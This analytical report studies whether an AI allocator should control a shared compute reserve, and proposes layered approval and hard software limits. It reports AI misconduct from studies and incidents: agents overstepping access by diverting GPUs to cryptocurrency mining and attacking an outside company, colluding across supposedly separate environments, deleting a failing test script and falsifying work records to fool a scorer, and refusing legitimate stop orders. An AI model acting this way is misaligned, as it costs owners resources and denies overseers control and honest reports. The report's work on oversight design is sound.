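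Rehm then gave the agents a common treasury of 100 fish in the fatal condition, which is the nearest either experiment came to a central reserve. Survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, all five agents survived to the end because they passed laws to share out the treasury. This is encouraging, but the treasury should have been enough in every run, since the lake fell at most seven fish a round short over 12 rounds. Nothing left the treasury unless the agents voted for it, and in most runs they either failed to pass the right measures in time or overfished the lake anyway.

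A separate test let one agent pass laws without a vote. Survival was 15.0%, which Rehm found was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.5% under majority rule. The agent in this test had no treasury to hand out, and no agent was in charge in the treasury test, so neither shows how an AI allocator with a real reserve would perform.

A law that would immediately remove an agent named on the ballot from the group won 8.3% of the individual votes. The same law won 54.7% when it would remove someone in a later crisis, although most voters' explanations showed that they knew what it would do. Team agents running a pool by agreement might vote in a similar way, though losing some nodes for a week is far less serious than exile. A standing rule that all loans end after seven days would then pass much more easily than a proposal to take 15 nodes back from a particular team today, so the organisation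 should get its recall rules agreed while the pool is still full.

### Counting what the teams really hold

The disagreement depends on how an organisation's total slack changes when it pools its reserves, but none of this evidence includes total slack before and after pooling. Measuring it requires counting all the nodes that the teams and the pool hold, then subtracting the nodes that the work needs. Shortages must be counted too, because slack can also fall when teams go without nodes they need.

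The hard part of counting the total stock is finding the spare capacity that teams hide or have forgotten. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) monitored 14 costly Nvidia GPUs over 18 days of production use. Their average utilisation was 0.11%, but loaded models occupied up to 79 gigabytes of memory on some of them. Those GPUs would have counted as busy if measured by memory and idle if measured by computing. The count should use both measures, along with how long each reservation lasts and how much of each request the job used.

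Even that misses a team that fills its spare nodes with work nobody asked for. The owners could test for this by taking 20 nodes from a randomly chosen team for a week, promising to return them immediately in an emergency. If no work that anybody wanted arrives late, the team had at least 20 nodes to spare that week. The owners would have to repeat the test, because a reserve is meant for bad weeks and one good week proves little.

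The organisation could also move eight teams to a pool and leave the other eight with their own margins for comparison. This would avoid a weakness in Google's study of 500 jobs, whose owners were using more memory every month regardless of Autopilot. Eight teams hold 320 spare nodes. If their needs are independent and they trust the pool, about 113 will be enough. If they secretly keep half their margins, the total number of spare nodes will be about 273, and if they keep everything, about 433. Their combined use varies by about 57 nodes from week to week, so an eight-week average would be accurate to within about 40 nodes, which is enough to tell these outcomes apart.

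Eight weeks is probably too short to test the teams' trust, though. A pool of the agreed size runs out about one week in 44, so there is an 83% chance that no team would be refused a loan during the trial. Teams may give up their margins willingly until the first refusal and start padding again after it. To find out, the owners would have to keep counting for a year or more, or deliberately turn down a few reasonable requests and count the teams' spare nodes a month later.

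## How AI systems behave when they control budgets and compute

The comparison of one pool with sixteen margins assumed that every holder had a 5% chance of failing in a given year. People who would put an AI in charge of a pool and people who wouldn't disagree about how far off that figure is. An AI allocator might fail because it is bad at sizing and dividing a reserve, which better models or a simple formula could fix. It might also be good at the job but inclined to use the resources for something else, in which case more skill would make matters worse. Researchers have tested skill and inclination separately.

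### Running a company's cash

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models as finance chief of a simulated consumer-lending company. The simulation, EnterpriseArena, covers 132 months, including expansion and recession. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month the model can make up to 20 enquiries and then take one action. It can ask lenders or shareholders for money, do nothing, or close the books, which gives it an accurate picture of the company's finances. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

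Only 16% of the runs lasted the full 132 months, and five of the models never lasted that long. Two finance professionals who played the same game survived every time.

Most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned. By then it was too late to raise money, because requests can fail and successful ones take one to six months to pay out. A finance chief who waits until six months of cash remain can be sure of surviving only if the first request succeeds. The professionals started raising money in the first 20 months and built up more than $150 million. The models mostly held too little cash because they had raised too little. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months, raised $1.7 million on average and ran out of money after about 43 months. Qwen3.5-397B ran forecasts throughout but almost never closed the books. It stuck to an optimistic plan it had made at the start,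 asked for money when the cash was nearly gone, and survived one run in five. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from the same family, raised $92 million on average and survived four runs in five.

The models failed even though the scoring rewarded a large reserve. A surviving company's score is five times its last year's revenue plus its cash, minus $5,000 for every enquiry. The formula subtracts nothing for debts or new shares, so each dollar borrowed and left in the bank adds a dollar to the score. Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' average score. EnterpriseArena can therefore reveal an agent that holds too little cash, but its scoring would reward one that holds far too much.

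On this evidence, an AI in charge of a cash reserve would be more likely to let it run down than to stockpile it. That somewhat eases the worry about hoarding, but teams would still go short. The gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks, because the two professionals may have been the same people as the two experts who checked the simulator's accounts. Both pairs had the same lengths of experience (more than 8 and more than 14 years). The models behind the 16% figure also date from March 2026 or earlier, and companies are already replacing them. OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

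### Dividing a fixed budget

EnterpriseArena doesn't test how an allocator chooses between rival teams, because it has none. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with contests in which six problems shared one budget. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, and the budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model would have used with no limit. The researchers also ran every problem alone, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to work out which division of the budget would have solved the most problems.

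In 71 of 72 comparisons the model solved fewer problems than that division would have, and in the other it tied. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than any in EnterpriseArena. When the models worked without tools on the tight budget, they spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem in the list, compared with an equal share of 17%. The problems were in random order, so the models' spending depended partly on which problem came first. An allocator with the same habit would give a disproportionate share of spare nodes to whichever team asked first.

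The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because the best division depends on how much of the budget each problem needed, which no model could know at the start. An equal split doesn't require that knowledge, and at the looser budget it would still have beaten at least three of the six models. This result favors the equal split, however, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the repeated solo attempts solved it within a sixth of the budget.

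Models that could run code and see how much budget was left usually did better. With tools and the tight budget, Opus 4.8 matched the best division of the budget in mathematics and came within 3% of it in abstract reasoning, but fell 37% short in programming. A more capable model may not close such gaps. Models with nearly equal scores on a general index of ability differed about as much in how well they divided a budget as models with very different scores.

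Imposing a spending rule on the models sometimes helped. The researchers made three models try every problem once before spending more on any of them. All three then solved more programming problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.6 out of six to 4.1. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the same rule helped some models and hurt others. The researchers think it works in programming because running the code quickly shows which attempts are making progress. An allocator could apply a similar rule by giving each team a few nodes first and lending more only to jobs that make measurable progress. This would work badly for research whose results take months to appear.

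### Forecasts that are wrong in the same direction

Each team's agent also has to tell the allocator how much it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on a job without a budget limit. For each step, they then replayed the recording up to that point and asked the same model how much more it would spend. The model could answer with a range or declare the job impossible. They tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs, and a warehouse that the model ran for 24 simulated weeks with limits on money, time and storage space.

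In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. On jobs that were going to fail, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that figure fell sharply only in the last fifth.

Google's engineers request more resources than they need because running out hurts them, whereas the models in this test had nothing to lose from a low answer. An agent that has run short a few times might learn to pad its requests too, but this test can't show whether it would.

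Forecast errors that all go the same way are especially bad for a pool. Suppose all sixteen agents run on one model, and each forecasts an average need of 100 nodes when the true average is 110. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel, but these add up to 160 nodes, the entire pool. An organisation that trusted the forecasts would use up its reserve in an average week and run short in half of all weeks, instead of one week in 44. Planning from recorded use would avoid this.

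A simple calculation may predict spending as well as a model does. In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a straight-line projection, which assumes that each remaining step will use as much as the average step so far. The models' estimates of storage space were usually more accurate, especially early on, but the projection was often as accurate on cost.

The models' pessimism was still useful when they expressed it. Stopping a job as soon as the model called it impossible would have avoided 28% to 64% of the text that failed jobs generated, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether the puzzle was still solvable from about 26% to 90%. It also improved the model's ranges for the remaining cost, but more than half of them still missed the true figure.

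### Low rates of taking more than the job needs

The skill tests suggest that current agents keep too little in reserve, but they can't show whether an agent would take resources it shouldn't. The theory of instrumental goals predicts that it might, since spare compute is useful for almost any goal.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. In each run, a model did ten maintenance tasks in a row, such as configuring a login service or finding the program that was using the most processor time. Each task had a proper solution but also gave the model a chance to take more than it needed, such as permanent access to the machine. In some runs, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In others, they warned that someone would review its work for shortcuts. The remaining runs had either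 both or neither. Each model did ten runs in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge read the logs and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40, or 1.4% of all the tasks. The corrected rates ran from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five models were at or below about 1.5%. Gemini's rate was partly due to confusion, because it could see the names of upcoming tasks and started on them before anyone asked. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate.

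The average rate for acquiring resources alone was 0.87% without the human correction. This category includes hoarding compute, exploring the network and collecting data that the task didn't need, so the rate for hoarding compute must be lower. GPT-5 mini's rate of 3.7% accounts for more than half of the average, and every other model's rate was below 1%.

These rates are low, but the models had little to gain from hoarding. Each task lasted at most 25 steps, and no other team wanted the machine. Power-seeking was also more common in harder tasks, appearing in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless. They agreed with the judge on the whole sample and assumed the rest were harmless too. If 1% of the 2,749 tasks actually involved power-seeking, the number of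 cases would rise from 40 to about 67.

Cheating on the tests was more common than taking resources. GPT-5 mini cheated in 8.9% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 8.4%. After failing for 15 steps to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that would have tested the server. An allocator that behaved this way would be more likely to distort its owners' rating of it than to seize nodes for itself. For example, it might record a refused request as withdrawn.

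### GPUs that mined cryptocurrency

At least one AI agent has diverted compute. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, a coding model, used some of the GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. This happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The developers began investigating when a cloud firewall reported security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration error or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times, and the training records showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. No task had asked for the mining or the connection, and neither was necessary to complete a task.

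Here an AI misdirected compute in a real system at its owners' expense, though its aim is unclear. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which fits the theory, but they don't show that the mining helped the agent with anything. The agent could also have been repeating something it had seen in its training data. The developers give no figures for how often the mining happened or how much compute it used, so the case shows that diversion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

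A firewall unrelated to the agent's work raised the alarm, and the records of training progress had shown no sign of a problem. A GPU that is mining cryptocurrency looks busy, so a utilisation check would not have caught it. An organisation that let an AI allocate 160 nodes would need to know what the nodes were computing as well as whether they were in use, and would need that information from a source the AI could not edit.

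### Agents that were supposed to be separate

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they all used the same internal software store and started leaving each other messages in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

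*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs these events from the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' work. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for clues about the automated scorer, so that they could get a passing mark on impossible exercises. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Along the way they ran programs in a cloud workspace rented by another company's customer, which diverted someone else's compute.

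Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. All of them could reach the same software store, and many faced the same kind of impossible exercise.

At the start of July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the store. OpenAI paused some of its tests, tried to fix the weakness the agents had used, and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were leaving messages in the new store.

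Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. They ran experiments that might break their own exercise, and others recruited agents that were low on budget to take this risk. This weakens the case for separate margins, and the arithmetic of independent failures does not account for it. The case assumes that each team's agent will guard its own 40 nodes, but an agent that will sacrifice its own task for a neighbour with no claim on it may hand over its team's nodes just as easily.

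METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and it reports that the agents made errors. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered. The broad outline is probably reliable because it rests on the messages themselves, but the exact counts may not be.

### How often an agent joins in

The 5% used earlier is the chance that a holder fails by itself. The events at OpenAI depended more on the chance that an agent joins in once another has gone wrong. No test described here measured that second chance for agents doing ordinary work.

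Suppose each of the sixteen teams' agents still has a 5% chance of going wrong by itself in a given year, so there is a 56% chance that at least one does. If one does, each of the others joins it with some fixed probability. An organisation with a pool has the same sixteen agents plus an allocator, which can go wrong by itself or join them. The table shows the chance of losing at least 160 nodes in a year.

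| Chance that each other agent joins in | Sixteen margins | One pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 56% | 32% |
| 90% | 56% | 53% |

Separate margins are safer than a pool only if agents join in less than about 6% of the time. Above that rate, the pool is less likely to lose 160 nodes. If nine in ten agents joined in, the organisation would lose about 580 of the 640 nodes held in separate margins in a failure, but at most 160 from a pool.

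The agents on OpenAI's message board would belong in the bottom row, but they were unusual because they had already found each other, most were stuck on impossible work, and many had spent days trying to cheat. Sixteen agents with solvable tasks and no way to exchange messages might belong in the top row. The owners could run the allocator on a different model from the teams' agents, and let the teams reach it only through a form with fields for a number of nodes and a date. This should make the allocator less likely to join without changing anything about the sixteen agents. With separate margins, the owners would have to do the same for all 120 pairs of teams.

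### Low test rates and large incidents

A 1.4% rate in tests is compatible with an attack by 700 agents. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents that week. If it launched 20,000 or more, at most 6% of them ever used the message board, and a tester who picked 20 agents at random would probably have found no more than one that had.

Even a low rate of overreach can also matter when an allocator handles many requests. About eight of the sixteen teams need more than their basic 100 nodes in an average week, so they make roughly 400 requests a year. If an allocator took more than it should in 0.87% of them, it would do so three or four times a year. Most of these events would be trivial, such as keeping data it didn't need, like most of those that Azarm and colleagues found. At the same rate, a pool as busy as LinkedIn's, which handled 3,206 requests in a 14-hour peak period,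 would have about 28 events in that time.

Neither the tests nor the incidents give a failure rate for an AI allocator. The tests used short, ordinary tasks that one agent could do alone. The incidents involved models in training or under evaluation, and agents that ran for days on work that was sometimes impossible. Power-seeking increased on harder tasks, which suggests that the test results and the incidents are connected, and that an allocator would be most dangerous when it could not meet its targets honestly. Cutting its pool too far would put it in that position.

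### Taking compute and refusing to give it back

The ROME agent diverted GPUs, and the agents at OpenAI used other people's computers, but none of them controlled a reserve that its owners then tried to take back. Diverting compute and defending a reserve may well have different causes. An agent can divert compute carelessly or because it is copying a habit, but to defend a reserve it must notice a coming loss and act to prevent it.

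The nearest evidence on whether models defend what they control comes from a part of the SysAdmin test that does not count towards the power-seeking rates. Partway through some of the work, the models received a security alert telling them to stop, with the correct verification code from their original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded a signed message, a form of proof the system didn't have. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, reasoning that an attacker could have copied the code. Grok 4 sometimes refused, treating the alert as a trick. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

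These models were defending their instructions against a suspected fraud and had no stock to protect, but the effect on the owners could be the same. If the owners discovered that an intruder held 120 nodes and told the allocator to recall them, the allocator might decide that their message was the real attack. A suspicious allocator is useful, because an intruder might well begin by sending it false orders, and training it to obey more readily would make capture easier. The owners would do better to keep a way of recalling nodes that doesn't need the allocator's agreement.

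The agents at OpenAI also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All of these entries were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records. An allocator that learned to do this could hide a six-month loan from an audit, even if it only wanted a better rating.

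A direct test of whether an AI defends its reserve would put it in charge of a pool that other agents draw on and that the owners can shrink. None of the experiments described here did this. In Rehm's fishery no single agent controlled the treasury, and in EnterpriseArena lenders collect their debts but the owners never try to shrink the cash reserve. A researcher could build the test from the sixteen teams. In half of the runs, the owners would announce that they will cut the pool from 160 nodes to 120 in a month. The researcher would then compare the two halves by how often the allocator made a long loan that would block such a cut. If the rate was 5% without an announcement and 15% with one, about 140 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Repeating the test with an allocator whose rating drops when the pool runs out would show how much that motive adds.

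## Approval in several layers

Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how often AI allocators fail, so the owners of a pool have good reason to limit the damage one failure can do. Layered approval does this by requiring stricter review for larger releases. Software alone may approve a small loan, while a very large one needs several reviewers in turn, any of whom can stop it.

### Thresholds and running totals

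For the pool of about 230 nodes, which leaves every team its basic 100, the thresholds might look like this:

| Loan | Who must agree | Requests in a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 nodes for up to a week | Software that checks the running totals | 280 |
| 21 to 40 nodes, or any loan of one to four weeks | One reviewer | 110 |
| More than 40 nodes, or any loan longer than four weeks | Three reviewers in turn | 20 |

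One reviewer would see about 130 requests a year, and the other two would see about 20 each. These counts assume that need is normally distributed and that loans last a week.

The thresholds cover time as well as size because a long loan is hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate, which sorts an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. The loan that protected 40 nodes from a planned cut for six months tied up ten times as much capacity as a one-week loan of 100 nodes would, but a threshold based on size alone would have required only one reviewer.

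An intruder who controlled the allocator could avoid the approval thresholds by splitting a large loan into small ones. Eleven loans of 20 nodes, made in a few minutes, would take 220 of the 230 nodes without anyone's consent. The owners therefore need a cap on the total of all small loans, such as the 80 nodes suggested earlier, over any seven days in a row. If the count restarted every Monday, the intruder could take 80 nodes on Sunday night and 80 more the next morning. The software should also add up the small loans to each team, so that two loans of 20 go to a reviewer as one loan of 40, and treat a renewed loan as one long loan.

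An allocator might split a loan without intending harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, quotes a practitioner who refused several requests and then saw the agent continue by another method. Similarly, an allocator that fails to get 40 nodes approved could submit two requests for 20.

Reviewers who see one request at a time can also miss harm that results from several actions combined. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

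In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's rules. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the rules and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts with a statement of the combined effect approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, so the firmer conclusion is that reviewers need the history in some form. An approval screen for a pool could show that a loan of 30 nodes would bring a team's total to 70 for the third week running and leave 45 in the pool.

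The software should record each proposal, what each reviewer saw, how long they took, what they decided and why, and what then left the pool. It has to collect this itself, because the allocator's own account may be mistaken or false. An approval should cover only the team, amount and term that the reviewer saw, and should lapse if any of them changes.

### Misses that reviewers share

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 90% of bad releases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or one in 1,000. But if they all read the same misleading summary, all three can miss the same bad release.

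Reliability engineers estimate the effect of such common-mode failures with the beta-factor model, which K.N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, explain that the model splits each component's failures into those that strike it alone and those that strike every component together. The factor β is the shared fraction. If each reviewer misses a fraction $Q$ of bad releases, the chance that all $n$ reviewers miss one is about

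$$P \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^n$$

With $Q$ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and each reviewer's separate part is 0.09. Three reviewers together then miss 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107 of bad releases, or about 1 in 93. That is more than ten times the 0.001 they would miss if their errors were independent.

| Reviewers | No shared misses | A tenth shared | Three tenths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
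| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 29 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 33 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 33 |

If a tenth of the misses are shared, a fourth reviewer catches almost nothing more, and no number of reviewers can bring the miss rate below 1 in 100. The model is pessimistic because in it a shared cause makes every reviewer miss the problem, while in practice it might affect only two out of three.

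The owners would gain more by reducing what the reviewers have in common than by adding reviewers. Rausand and Lundteigen list using the same software, staff and procedures among the causes of components failing together, and separation and diversity among the defences. One reviewer could work from the allocator's summary, another from the raw usage records, and the third could phone the team that asked for the nodes.

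For sensors, the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 1% and 10%, and an older checklist gives 0.1% to 30%. Three reviewers with the same manager and the same screen may well share more of their mistakes than three sensors do. When inspectors find a deficiency in a component that could also have affected its backups, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, raises its estimate of the chance that they all fail together. The owners of a pool could follow the same rule. If one reviewer approves a planted loan to a nonexistent team, the owners should trust the other two reviewers less until they have tested them.

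### How carefully people review

A catch rate of 90% is generous, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Choosing a rating is harder than refusing a loan, and a real product would probably be wrong less often. But an allocator is likely to have made many more than ten good decisions before its first bad proposal.

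Advice from people can mislead reviewers too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Reviewers who work in turn should therefore decide without seeing whether the previous reviewer approved. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they must make their own decision before seeing it, which supports having each reviewer write down a figure first.

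The number of requests also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its users for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

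That rate is below the one in five at which a single reviewer starts to make a pool safer. Three such reviewers in turn would let through 65% of bad releases, even if their mistakes were unrelated. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than the owner of a real reserve. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these requests. But the owners of a pool could run the same test, and 1,053 people is a large sample.

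Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Many of those rejections may be a matter of taste, but the rate suggests that people examine a whole plan more carefully than a single step. A reviewer may likewise judge one request for 30 nodes for a week better than thirty smaller ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that sending every action for review can be less safe than sending fewer.

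People who face too many approval requests also look for ways around them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. The reviewers of a pool could similarly skip review by giving a familiar team standing approval.

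The pool's busiest reviewer handles 130 requests a year, far fewer decisions than these users make, but care can decline at low volumes too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Half of them did 17 or fewer reviews in the seven months studied. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The agents may have written better code by the end, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The longer wait probably reflects a backlog, so teams could end up waiting longer for a less careful review.

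The record of decisions can show some of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, fewer disagreements with the agent, and reviewers who stop asking questions when the stakes rise.

### What a steady error rate can show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when requests for approval outgrew the reviewers at a software firm. It covers 802 developers at the firm, which told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written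 human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

The share of changes that the firm accepted and the share that it later reversed both stayed roughly flat. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because much more broken code would have led to more reversals and urgent repairs. But the acceptance rate shows little about quality once reviewers have become more lenient, since it records their own decisions. The share of reversals can also mislead. Reversals per developer grew 1.4 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, so the share fell even though people had more mistakes to undo. Neither figure measures security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

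These measures would be weaker still for a reserve. The owners could count how many loans the reviewers approve and how many they recall early, but a wrongly approved loan usually ends when its term is up rather than being recalled. If the allocator favoured one team for a year, both figures might look normal. The planted proposals are a better measure because the owners know in advance which ones are bad.

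### AI reviewers

Anthropic also ran an automatic classifier on the testers' dangerous commands. It blocked 89% of them and did equally well at the end of a long session, so using an AI reviewer in one of the layers looks attractive.

In the published counts, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which lowered the share of commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well. Separate screens and separate data cannot remove that kind of shared miss, because its cause lies in the request.

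Reviewers built on the allocator's own model would probably share far more of their mistakes, since they have the same blind spots from training. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 11% of bad releases. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss about 1 in 750. If half their misses were shared, all three would miss about 1 in 18, and if all were shared, 1 in 9, the same as one reviewer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of AI grading of answers to surgical patients' questions, warns that errors can be correlated when one AI evaluates another, and that AI judges may prefer output like their own. Copies of one model may also help each other, as the agents at OpenAI did in July.

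An AI reviewer that comes from a different developer and works from the raw usage records should have less in common with the allocator. People are still useful as reviewers because they can phone a team to confirm that it exists. The best use of an AI reviewer may be to read all 400 requests a year, including the small ones, and pass the suspicious ones to a person. This could add scrutiny without giving the AI the power to release compute or money.

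### Limits that ordinary software enforces

An AI agent can't persuade a program that only compares numbers. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving every agent a contract that limits the text it may generate, the outside services it may call, the money it may spend and the time it may take. A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after every step and halts the agent when it reaches a limit. It also keeps a record for audit.

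Ye and Tan start from a case in late 2025 in which two agents in a team of four kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. Any single request would have looked harmless, but a cap on total spending would have stopped the loop on the first day.

An agent with a contract can pass part of its budget to other agents. If it has a budget $B$ and gives its helpers budgets $b_1, b_2, \dots$, the rule is

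$$\sum_i b_i \le B$$

A team with a 30-node loan could therefore divide the nodes among its agents in any way, but could not hand out more than 30. Budget that an agent doesn't use goes back to a shared pool. In 50 trials with three agents on a research task, the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total available.

One agent still used 56,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) against a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count the tokens a model call has used only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop the one in progress. Node loans don't have this problem, because the size of a loan is known before the software releases any nodes. For a cash reserve that pays for model calls, the owners should set the budget below the true limit by the cost of the largest likely call.

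Fixed limits can also stop useful work. In another test, agents under contract used 90% less text to write programs but solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without limits. The test had only 70 problems, so the difference could be chance or a real loss.

Limits complement reviewers because they still hold when a misleading summary has deceived all three. Suppose the software refuses to release more than 120 nodes in any seven days, whoever has approved them. An urgent repair that needs 100 nodes can go ahead if no more than 20 others have been released that week. A deception that would have emptied a pool of 230 nodes releases at most 120 in the first week, and the owners have a few days to notice.

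### What the layers cost

If three reviewers take two days each, one after another, a team that asks for 50 nodes for the coming week gets its answer after six days and has one day left to use them. Reviewing at the same time would cut the wait to two days, but all three reviewers would then have to read every large request, including those the first would have refused.

Longer waits push teams back to keeping their own spare capacity, as the engineers at Amazon showed. If a team's need drifts at random, a wait three times as long calls for about 1.7 times the spare capacity. A team that kept 10 spare nodes because of a two-day wait would keep about 17 because of a six-day one. Sixteen such teams would keep almost 120 extra nodes, or about $28 million of chips, to cover the time reviewers spend on some 20 requests a year. A fast route for emergencies would remove much of this pressure, but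 intruders would describe their requests as emergencies. The fast route should therefore allow only short loans and send each one to a reviewer the next day.

Reviewers in several layers also refuse legitimate requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best display approved 85.8% of the legitimate requests. If a request needed approval from three such reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated, only 63% of legitimate requests would get through, and the teams would lose about seven of their 20 large loans a year. Reviewers who can question a team before refusing should do better than the volunteers, who could only approve or deny.

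The approval process itself also comes under pressure. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the queue of changes awaiting thorough review never returned to its earlier speed, and the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers. Google researchers complained that compute was hard to get, and some left. A team that cannot leave can lobby for higher thresholds, so the owners should decide in advance who may change them.

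### Which failures the layers stop

Layered approval works best against capture. With one reviewer who catches 80% of bad proposals, the chance of losing the pool is about 2% a year. Three reviewers who each catch 90% would lower it to about 0.2%, if a tenth of their misses and a tenth of their own failures, such as stolen passwords, are common to all three. About half of that 0.2% comes from a single cause that compromises all three reviewers. The total is below the 0.7% chance of losing 160 nodes from sixteen independent margins. If the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the chance would be roughly 3%, compared with 5% with no reviewers. An intruder who controls the allocator can still take up to 80 nodes in small loans.

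Layered approval helps much more with large misdirections of resources, which a reviewer can reverse, than with small ones. If the allocator gives one team 10 extra nodes every week, each grant stays under every threshold, and only the team's running total would reveal the pattern. If the reviewers' bonuses depend on the same flawed rating as the allocator's, they may approve the same bad choices.

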